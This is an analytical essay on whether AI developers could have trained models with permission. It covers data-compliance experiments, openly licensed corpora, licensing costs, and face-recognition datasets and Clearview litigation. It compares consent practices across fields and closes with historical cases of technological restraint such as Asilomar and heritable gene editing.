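Scaling up AI required text as well as chips, and developers have said they could not get enough text by asking permission. OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on public-domain works more than a century old might make an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, said in 2025 that if Britain alone made developers ask permission first, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight".

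Read literally, OpenAI's statement is nearly a truism, because copyright covers almost everything people write. That includes Wikipedia articles and most free software, whose authors let anyone reuse them. A developer can therefore train on copyrighted text with permission, an option OpenAI leaves out when it contrasts modern text with very old books. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to the word "necessary" in arguments for scraping. The word does need care, because whether unlicensed text is necessary depends on the goal. It might be necessary to build any useful language model, to build one as good as today's best, or only to build one as cheaply and quickly as a rival that scrapes.

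### Leaving out the sites that object

The easiest rule to test is that developers must drop every site that objects. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) compared models trained with and without such sites and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file at the time of each visit, so its archive still contains pages from sites that began to block crawlers later. Fan and colleagues removed the sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. The biggest losses were from news, science and medical sites.

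They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Obeying the objections did not seem to lower performance on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent and the compliant model averaged 42.8 percent.

The compliant model's small lead comes from a single test. On Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50 percent, it scored 57.5 to the other model's 52.2. Without Winogrande, the compliant model averages 41.1 and the other model 41.4. Neither the lead nor this deficit means much. On another of the ten tests, which has five possible answers per question, both models scored between 20 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing. Results from models this small can rule out a large general loss in performance, but they probably wouldn't reveal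 a modest one.

The compliant model was worse, however, at facts that come from tables and lists, and at resisting false statements written to fool language models. The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from nine blocked medical sites. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites brought no consistent gain. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of text.

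Copies of blocked articles also remained in the data. The share of documents with a 50-word passage matching the New York Times website fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, largely because other sites had republished the articles and did not block crawlers. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had objected, and the average score was still 42.6. Developers apparently don't need the publishers' own websites, but the experiment doesn't show how a model would perform without their journalism.

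The models may also have been too small to show how much knowledge is lost by training only on compliant data. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9 percent correctly and the compliant one 27.5 percent, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, answered 89.8 percent correctly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between full and compliant training could be wider for models that remember more.

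Publishers' text seems to matter more in a smaller language. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa et al., 2025) compared Norwegian models trained with and without copyrighted text that publishers control. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Newspapers probably helped because fewer other websites repeat their reporting in Norwegian than in larger languages. The result for fiction may partly reflect the tests, since most benchmarks don't measure whether a model can tell a story.

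Honouring objections is also a much weaker rule than asking permission, because even people who have never heard of robots.txt count as willing. Nobody had asked most of the people who wrote the remaining 92 percent of the tokens. Developers following the rule in 2019 would have lost even less data, because most of the sites that account for the bulk of the loss did not start blocking AI crawlers until 2023 or later.

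### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter experiment in *The Common Pile v0.1*, using only openly licensed works. They gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They left out collections whose licence labels they did not trust, because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant. They also left out text written by language models, because those models had usually learned from unlicensed work.

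An open licence is not quite consent to AI training, as Kandpal and colleagues admit. Many people chose their licences before they had any reason to think about language models. But the usual terms allow reuse in all media, including those not yet invented, so these owners did agree to broad use of their work.

Kandpal and colleagues used the collection to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared these with models, including Meta's Llama models, of the same size and trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had far more training. The averages below cover eleven tests. The last three columns show scores for academic knowledge (MMLU), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and programming (HumanEval).

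| Model | Training tokens | Average | Academic knowledge | Everyday situations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (1T) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| Comma (2T) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
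| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma is competitive with the matched models, but its results are uneven. Its lead over Llama 1 comes from the two programming tests. On the other nine, Llama 1 averages 59.9 and Comma 58.9. Comma does well on questions about academic subjects and clearly worse on those about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that openly licensed text contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport, where people describe ordinary life.

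The matched models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at filtering scraped text. Kandpal and colleagues allowed for this in a smaller experiment by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on their openly licensed text averaged 40.8, compared with 40.9 for OSCAR, a lightly filtered web collection, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered one. This is the cleanest measurement of what a developer loses by using only openly licensed text, and it puts the result about three points below the best scraped text.

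The much larger gap between Comma and Qwen3 is weak evidence about the effect of permission, because Qwen3 trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens and its developers had newer methods. But the difference in tokens does point to the developers' best argument, that too little text was available with permission. After cleaning, the Common Pile shrank to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at four bytes each. To reach 2 trillion, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, which they expected to bring diminishing returns. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 78 times the size of the cleaned collection. Text in other languages and material that owners might license for a fee would add to the supply, but nobody has shown that they could make up the difference.

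### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have honoured objections at much larger scale. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 20 times GPT-3's compute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The developers applied robots.txt objections even to pages that crawlers had collected earlier, as Fan and colleagues from the same Swiss programme had done. On tests of general language understanding, Apertus scored about the same as the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, though the best commercial models were well ahead of both.

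Microsoft seemed to promise something stricter when it launched its MAI models in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* said that "we don't rely on unlicensed or opaque data". The largest of the language models, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token. Microsoft AI (2026) reported pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens of publicly available and licensed human-written text. The programmer Simon Willison wondered whether Microsoft's coding model might be the first useful one trained without "an unlicensed dump of the web", but after reading the technical report, he added that the answer was no (Willison, 2026).

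Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists Common Crawl, public code on GitHub, Wikipedia, pages copied by the crawler for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and text from confidential commercial agreements among the model's sources. Microsoft confirms that some of the material is under copyright, but says it left out pages behind paywalls and sites that had opted out of training. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* compares relying on opt-outs to assuming that people who leave their doors unlocked consent to a break-in. The criticism of Microsoft for advertising the data as "appropriately licensed" is fair, because the phrase suggests that the owners agreed, when many of them had merely not objected.

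MAI-Thinking-1 is still useful evidence for the weaker rule. Its pretraining took about as much compute as Apertus's, some 20 times GPT-3's, so a developer can leave out objecting sites and still train a capable model at that scale. But neither Microsoft nor the Swiss developers trained an otherwise identical model with the excluded data added back, so no one can calculate the data compliance gap for either. Microsoft also had an advantage over newcomers because Bing's crawler collects pages for both search and training, and a site that blocks it altogether risks losing visitors from Bing. Microsoft honours tags that let owners control how it uses individual pages, but owners have to know about them.

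No developer has published a frontier model that follows the stricter rule of training only on text whose owners agreed, or a comparison that isolates how much performance such a model would lose by following it. Comma used about one seventy-fifth as much compute as MAI-Thinking-1. The loss at the frontier could be larger than the Comma results suggest, because bigger models absorb more rare facts and need more distinct text. It could also be smaller, because developers now rely less on copied text in the later stages of training. Microsoft, for example, used its own models to write exercises in mathematics, science and software engineering. But those models had first learned from the web, so this reduces the need for scraped text without removing it.

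### What a developer could have used in 2019

OpenAI's statement was about "today's leading AI models", and by January 2024 these needed far more text than GPT-3 did. The decision to scale came earlier, when models needed less text. OpenAI's scaling-law measurements used at most 23 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

Much of the Common Pile existed before 2020. About half of the raw text from reliably dated sources is from 2020 or later. If the same is true of the cleaned text, some 230 billion tokens were available by the end of 2019. More than a third of the cleaned text is patents, which Kandpal and colleagues used sparingly because they read so unlike ordinary prose. Without patents, the estimate falls to about 150 billion tokens, and a developer would have had to train on the text twice to match the number of tokens used to train GPT-3. Even the shorter of Comma's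 two training runs repeated the best sources more than that, about six times.

The overall figure may be an underestimate. Code made up 63 percent of the raw collection but only 14 percent after cleaning, so the dates of the code count too heavily in it. The sources with dates also exclude many old books and a large archive of American court decisions.

Openly licensed web pages were available too. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with suitable Creative Commons licences, which let authors allow reuse in advance. They counted 222 billion words, of which 160 billion, or 72 percent, came from snapshots taken by September 2019. Most of the 222 billion words were duplicates or poor text, and the final web collection was 58 gigabytes. If cleaning removed the same share of text from each year, about 42 gigabytes of the final collection would have been available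 in 2019, slightly more than the 40 gigabytes that OpenAI used for GPT-2.

So the text needed to discover the scaling curve existed, and probably enough to train a model of GPT-3's size, but nobody had collected it in one place. Other researchers had already written tools to find Creative Commons pages in Common Crawl and had released a collection of public-domain novels. Collecting the rest would have taken work like that of Kandpal and colleagues, who checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and picked out more than 2,000 YouTube channels whose owners allowed reuse. Academics and volunteers managed this by late 2024, and a company with OpenAI's money could have hired people to do it.

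It is less certain how good the resulting model would have been. The longer Comma run used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute and scored 49.8 on the test of academic knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 43.9 for GPT-3 on the same test in 2020. Comma benefited from at least five more years of research into training and filtering, so a model from 2019 would have done worse. But scraped text was also harder to filter well in 2019, so the three-point advantage that FineWeb has now would have been smaller. These figures would overstate how well the model handled conversation, because openly licensed text is short of the informal writing that made GPT-3 sound natural.

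### What permission would have cost

Cottier estimated that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as its compute. If the compute cost $5 million, a middling estimate, the data cost between $50,000 and $500,000. The text was cheap because OpenAI paid to download and filter it but paid almost none of the people who wrote it. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying authors for the work of writing a modern training corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

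A licence costs less than the labour of writing, since an author can sell the same text many times. No market for training licences existed in 2019, so the table below uses three hypothetical prices for a book's worth of text. It assumes 100,000 words per book and three words for every four tokens. The second column assumes a developer licenses all 300 billion tokens, the equivalent of 2.25 million books. The third assumes a developer trains mostly on free, openly licensed text and licenses 5 billion tokens of newer books and journalism, the equivalent of 37,500 books.

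| Price per book's worth of text | Licensing everything | Licensing 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4.5 million | $75,000 |
| $50 | $113 million | $1.9 million |
| $5,000 | $11 billion | $188 million |

The highest price is what HarperCollins offered to license a title for AI training in 2024, after ChatGPT had shown how valuable such text could be. OpenAI could not have afforded even the smaller purchase at that price. At $50 a book, the smaller purchase would have added less than 40 percent to a $5 million compute bill. OpenAI could have afforded to license everything only at around $2 a book. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much text a developer would have had to buy, and much less on whether it paid at all.

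Buying all the training data looks harder now. Licensing 30 trillion tokens, as many as MAI-Thinking-1 trained on, would cost $450 million even at $2 a book. Renting the chips to pretrain a later Microsoft model would cost about $58 million, at an assumed $4 an hour per chip. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 14.6 million chip-hours.

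Getting permission also takes time. Nobody could have written to the owner of every page in Common Crawl, so Clegg has a point if that is what asking permission means. Signing a few dozen contracts with large publishers, on top of using openly licensed text, would have been more manageable, although publishers often need their authors' agreement before they can sell such rights. If negotiating the contracts and checking licences had taken six months to a year, OpenAI could have lost its whole lead over the next developer. A company that expected its rivals to scrape had good reason to avoid that delay, but a rule that bound every developer would have delayed its rivals too.

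## Why some fields of AI asked permission and others did not

Developers of other kinds of AI have also had to choose between asking for data and taking it, and not all have made the same choice. These differences help test the three positions, which disagree about how much a field's customs and the burden of asking affect what developers do. Face recognition is a useful first case because its researchers often asked permission for years and then mostly stopped.

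### From photo sessions to the web

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveys 133 collections of face photographs, built between 1976 and 2019, that are now used to train or test face recognition. Early researchers had to hire models and photographers, control the lighting and label the pictures by hand. The US government paid for the best-known collection of this kind, FERET. In 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. The programme cost $6.5 million, or about $460 a picture, although some of the money went on developing and testing algorithms. Researchers in this period often recorded in their papers that the people in the pictures had agreed to take part. A government test in 2000 used unpaid volunteers who "had positively consented to the study".

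In 2007, researchers at the University of Massachusetts broke with the practice of asking for consent when they released Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used news photographs that other researchers had already gathered from Yahoo, and nobody asked the people in them. The collection contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, according to the paper that introduced it. (Raji and Fried give 1,680 people, which is the number who appear at least twice.) It had slightly fewer photographs than FERET, so a need for more pictures cannot explain why its makers did not seek consent.

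Face recognition researchers wanted varied photographs because programs of the time could fail when the light changed or a person smiled, aged or put on glasses. Photo sessions held most of these things constant. News photographs showed faces in varied conditions, and their captions already named the people in them. Volunteers could have provided variety too, by sending in their own snapshots. Some collections did rely on willing or paid contributors, but copying photographs from the web was much cheaper.

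Even under the earlier custom, consent was normal when a photographer had to meet the subject anyway, but less common when the pictures already existed. The largest collection from 1996 to 2007 had 121,589 images, which the government took from an archive of Mexican applicants' visa photographs. Officials also reused police mugshots.

The demand for scale came later. Raji and Fried found that the average collection grew from 11,250 images in 1996–2007 to 46,308 in 2007–2014 and 2.6 million after 2014. A few giant collections raise the last figure, but even without one that has 50 million images, the average is about 1.5 million, more than thirty times the previous one. The turning point was DeepFace, a neural network that Facebook trained in 2014 on about 4 million of its users' photographs. Google followed in 2015 with 200 million photographs of 8 million people, according to *Investigating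 the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020).

Most academics had no such private stores, so they trained on public collections, which consisted largely of celebrity photos copied from the web. Dulhanty and Wong list seven prominent ones from 2014 to 2018 and report that nobody obtained informed consent for any of them. The largest, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, had 10 million images of about 100,000 people. At FERET's cost per person, photographing that many people would have cost over $500 million. Paying 100,000 volunteers $20 each to contribute a hundred of their own snapshots would have cost $2 million, too much for most university groups but not for Microsoft.

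Some collections used photographs that users of the website Flickr had released under Creative Commons licences. This settled the copyright question for many uses, but the photographer had granted the licence, and the person in the picture might never have heard of it. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said in 2019 that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019 after critics publicised where the pictures came from, but other people had copies. Researchers at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a competition that same year. Dulhanty and Wong tested a model trained on it by searching for each person among a million other faces. The model identified people from its training data 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.7 percent for other people. Being in the collection made a person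 slightly easier to identify, and withdrawing the collection did not undo that effect. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes how researchers now also train on computer-generated faces, partly to ease such concerns.

### Google and Clearview

Training a program on faces is a separate decision from letting people use it to identify strangers, and Google chose to do only the first. In May 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* reports that he cited privacy. The system was not very good by later standards. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that it had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of them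 were online. But Google still did not offer a search engine for strangers' faces after 2015, when its technology was far better.

Google could wait because it made its money from advertising and no large rival offered face search. Facebook had built similar technology and, according to Kashmir Hill's book on Clearview, "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). The law was probably another reason to wait. Hill, a New York Times reporter, said in a talk at UVA Law that Facebook had considered offering face recognition in glasses but was "a little bit afraid that it might be illegal". Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting face data, and people there could sue.

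Schmidt also predicted that another company would "cross that line", according to Newser's *Google facial recognition too creepy for us*. The company was Clearview AI, a New York startup whose main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had made iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. He relied on open-source tools and published research. When Hill found the company in 2019, it had copied 3 billion faces from the public web and was selling searches to the police. By 2025 it had more than 60 billion, according to the National Law Review. Hill says Clearview's edge was "ethical arbitrage", a willingness to release what better-known companies had not dared to.

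This is good evidence for the determinist, since the product appeared even though two of the richest companies in the world had declined to release it. But about eight years passed between Schmidt's remarks and Hill's discovery. Almost nobody could photograph a stranger and look up their name during that time, so the companies' restraint probably caused a real delay.

Companies that practised restraint can also abandon it. In June 2026 WIRED found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's smart glasses. Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). It removed the code soon afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

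### What courts and regulators did to Clearview

The most effective limit on Clearview so far came from a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with that law. Its customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people on surveillance cameras. According to the federal appeals court opinion *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), its customers are now only federal and state agencies and their contractors.

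That opinion concerned a separate class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview had too little cash for a large settlement, so the lawyers agreed on a payment equivalent to 23 percent of the company if it was sold or went public. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* puts the estimated value of that share at $51.75 million, which works out to less than a tenth of a cent for each of 60 billion pictures. The deal would have given the people who sued a financial interest in Clearview's success. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal forced those people to endorse the activity they thought unlawful.

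In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement on procedural grounds. Residents of Illinois would have received ten shares each, those of three other states five, and everyone else one, yet nobody had represented the people who would have received the least. The judges saw no inherent problem with the equity stake or with letting Clearview carry on, and noted that a trial might have used up the company's assets before it could pay anyone. In the earlier two-company game, a large enough penalty made asking permission the better choice. Such a penalty is hard to enforce against a startup like Clearview, which can gain a lot by scraping but has little money to pay if it loses.

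Foreign regulators have found it hard to enforce their orders. The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to the regulator's jurisdiction in October 2026, more than four years after the fine, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The dispute is partly about whether a company abroad that serves foreign police forces is monitoring people in Britain. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial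 recognition as monitoring*.

Clearview left Canada in July 2020. Vlačihová judges in *60 miliard tváří* that the European Union's attempts to enforce its privacy law against the company have not gone well. The American immigration agency ICE is a paying customer, according to Cushing and Masnick. Law has therefore affected who can search the faces much more than whether Clearview collects them.

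### Music, pictures and code

Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control most of the world's commercially successful recordings. The startups Suno and Udio nevertheless trained music generators on recordings without permission. Suno told a court that its data included essentially all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet. The three companies sued both startups in June 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both, in deals that included licences for new services. So the most ambitious music developers trained their models without permission, but had to negotiate within about two years.

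Stability AI licensed the training data for its music generator but not for its image generator. It trained Stable Diffusion, the image generator it released in 2022, on pictures listed in LAION, a collection of captions and web addresses for billions of images. For Stable Audio, its 2023 music generator, it licensed about 800,000 recordings and sound effects from a music library called AudioSparx. Copyright protects both photographs and songs, but millions of people owned the photographs, while a few companies with experienced lawyers owned most of the famous songs. A single contract with a library also supplied enough music to train on.

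Adobe got permission, in a sense, for the pictures it used to train Firefly, the image generator it launched in 2023. It said it had trained the model on Adobe Stock, its library of pictures for sale, and on openly licensed and public-domain images. Photographers had already agreed to terms that Adobe read as allowing this. Some complained that nobody had asked them about AI, and Adobe later paid contributors a bonus. Permission cost Adobe money, but it was also a selling point because Adobe sells software to businesses that fear copyright suits.

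Permission is unusually easy to establish for code because programmers often put a standard licence beside it in a file that software can read. In 2022 BigCode, an open research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, used these files to build The Stack, a collection of code under permissive licences. The project also let programmers check whether their code was included and ask to have it removed. A later version weakened the original rule by adding code that had no licence.

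OpenAI and GitHub had access to the same licence files as BigCode when they launched Copilot, a programming assistant, in 2021. They trained it on public code without limiting themselves to permissively licensed code, and programmers sued the following year. BigCode had a stronger reason to ask permission because it planned to publish its collection, which anyone could then inspect and complain about, while OpenAI kept its own private. BigCode's members also wanted to show that a developer could respect programmers' wishes.

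### Hospital records and weather

Medical records are not on the public web, so AI developers usually have to get them from a hospital. In the United States, a hospital can share records for research if patients authorise it, a review board waives that requirement, or the hospital removes identifying details. MIMIC is a widely used collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with identifying details removed. Researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can use it, but the patients were not individually asked for permission. UK Biobank, by contrast, recruited half a million volunteers who agreed to let researchers study their health.

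Medicine therefore restricts access to data but does not always require consent, and its institutions sometimes break the rules. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The British data regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how their records would be used.

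In meteorology, AI developers rarely need to choose between asking for data and taking it without permission, because public agencies share most of it. National weather services run networks of ground stations, balloons and buoys, and exchange observations through the World Meteorological Organization. Martin and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, call this "state scale" and contrast it with "entrepreneurial scale", in which technology companies gather data from their users to build better models and attract more users. More users would not usually make a weather forecast more accurate, so a company has less reason to keep the data to itself.

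Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind built the first prominent AI weather models from about 2022, using data sets that public institutions had assembled over decades. These companies compete fiercely in other areas of AI, so rivalry alone does not make developers take data without permission. But Martin and Lin, who interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists, expect AI developers to bypass the public data sets and rely more on private suppliers of observations. The use of public data also depends on governments continuing to fund the agencies that provide it.

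### Which factor explains the differences

The law as written explains only part of the difference. Copyright covers songs, photographs, code and web pages, yet developers treated them differently. Stricter privacy rules help explain why medicine is more careful, but they work mainly because hospitals hold the records and can refuse to hand them over.

Professional custom did little to protect consent in face recognition. Researchers stopped asking for it within a few years of finding a cheaper source of varied pictures, although the people in the pictures had as much at stake as before. Custom had more effect in code, where programmers' licences made The Stack possible, but Copilot's developers could ignore those licences.

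The difficulty of getting permission explains more. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) shows that permission is especially hard to get for text. Software can find a web page that mentions a Creative Commons licence, but it cannot determine whether the licence covers the article or only a photograph in it. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books from 1929 to 1989 are in the public domain because their copyright was not renewed, but nobody has identified the titles. Checking a single code file is much easier, yet Copilot's developers still did not seek permission.

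The best single explanation is probably how few people or organisations control the data. Adobe, hospitals and weather agencies held collections that outsiders could not easily copy. Record companies could not stop the copying, but they could afford to sue and had a lot to gain from it. Faces, web pages and code belonged to many people, most of whom had too little money at stake to sue alone. Concentrated control also makes permission cheaper, because a developer needs fewer contracts, so these cases cannot fully separate the effect of control from the effect of cost. The cases are also few, and Suno and Udio show that developers may risk copying without permission even when the owners are powerful.

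Concentrated control of data protects the organisations that hold it better than the people it describes or who created it. The Royal Free agreed to share records without properly informing its patients, and Adobe relied on contracts that photographers had signed before Firefly existed. A deal with a record company also does not prove that its musicians wanted to take part.

### What a determinist can answer

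A determinist can reply that developers asked permission mainly where they could not take the data or where asking was easy. Face recognition researchers asked for consent while they needed photo sessions, and most stopped asking once they didn't. Lawsuits made developers of AI music generators pay, but people can still generate songs. On this account, the fields differ in who gets paid and how soon, but the technology arrives in all of them.

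Much of this is right, and it also fits the view that competition determines what developers do. These fields offer few examples of a developer giving up a large advantage out of respect for the data's owners. Web text resembled face photographs more than weather data because it was public, varied and free to copy, and its owners were scattered. Someone who had studied face recognition in 2018 could have predicted that language-model developers would copy web text without asking permission.

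But the reply is inconsistent with the claim that developers were bound to take data without permission. If it is right, their behaviour depends on who holds the data and how well those holders can defend it, which people can change. American songwriters once had the same problem as today's bloggers, since no composer could visit every restaurant that played their songs. In 1914 a group of them founded ASCAP, which licenses its members' music collectively and sues those who will not pay. Part of the music industry's strength comes from organisations like ASCAP, which people built over decades. No comparable society could license most of the web's text when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

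## Technologies that societies held back, redirected or failed to stop

ASCAP changed who got paid when restaurants played songs, without keeping songs out of restaurants. Societies have also tried to redirect or stop whole technologies. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, finds the record discouraging. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay that disputes his view, he asks in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people have ever said no to anything like AI, and answers that for such widely useful technologies "proliferation is the default".

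### Counting what nobody built

The writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40. In *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium), he concludes that bans only postpone technologies, and for shorter and shorter periods. But his chart of how long bans lasted leaves out those still in force. A ban that began fifty years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it lasted less than fifty years. Recent bans would therefore look short even if most were still in force.

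Kelly also counted only official bans. Matthijs Maas's much broader collection includes technologies that people delayed, cancelled or never got round to building. Writing online as MMMaas, he put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper research. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives examples. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

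Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss because people remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop better than the ones that were cancelled. Those who do notice a cancelled weapon may assume that it would never have worked.

Crediting restraint for a technology that failed on its merits is the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. Maas writes that electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, then declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But early batteries were heavy and held little energy, which is enough to explain why drivers would choose petrol cars for long trips. Many of his cases also concern a single country, and a technology that one country gives up may continue elsewhere with little delay.

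Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a collection, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies people could have built. The six cases below are better documented, but they are not a random sample either.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him against putting such genes near bacteria that live in the human gut, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg held off. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a worldwide pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. By Berg's account, quoted by Vermeer (2024) in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, all university and industrial laboratories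 observed the pause.

On 27 February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed to resume the research under safety rules. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA containing toxin genes, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Official American guidelines followed in July 1976.

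The pause lasted about seven months, but the rules shaped laboratory work for decades. They lasted partly because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, made them binding on the research it paid for. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* adds that they influenced private companies, and that NIH relaxed them as researchers came to understand the risks better. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local regulation enabled biotechnology companies to operate around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of them.

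Asilomar is weaker evidence for restraint than its fame suggests, because the scientists gave up so little. They paused their research together, so nobody fell behind, and they expected to resume soon. They also wanted to avoid harsher limits. Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The debate came anyway, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to get courts to forbid the research.

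It is also unclear how much harm the rules prevented. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records Berg's 2008 observation that researchers had carried out countless experiments without a reported incident. That could mean that the rules worked or that the danger had been small all along. The episode does show that competitive researchers can hold back for several months without a law, at least when they belong to a small community with a common funder. Such a pause would be harder to arrange today because gene-altering tools are cheap and widespread. *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (Central Florida Public Media, 2025) reports doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again. Even so, some biologists have called for a moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

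### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Governments disagreed too much about the ethics to reach an effective global agreement, but Sandberg thinks the restriction still succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology.

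Heritable gene editing is a harder test, because some parents would like to spare their children a genetic disease. *Governing with public engagement* recounts that an American presidential commission distinguished in 1982 between altering a patient's own cells and making changes that children inherit. The distinction became urgent once researchers had CRISPR-Cas9, a precise editing tool, by 2013. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on heritable changes. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, saying he had edited them as embryos to resist HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

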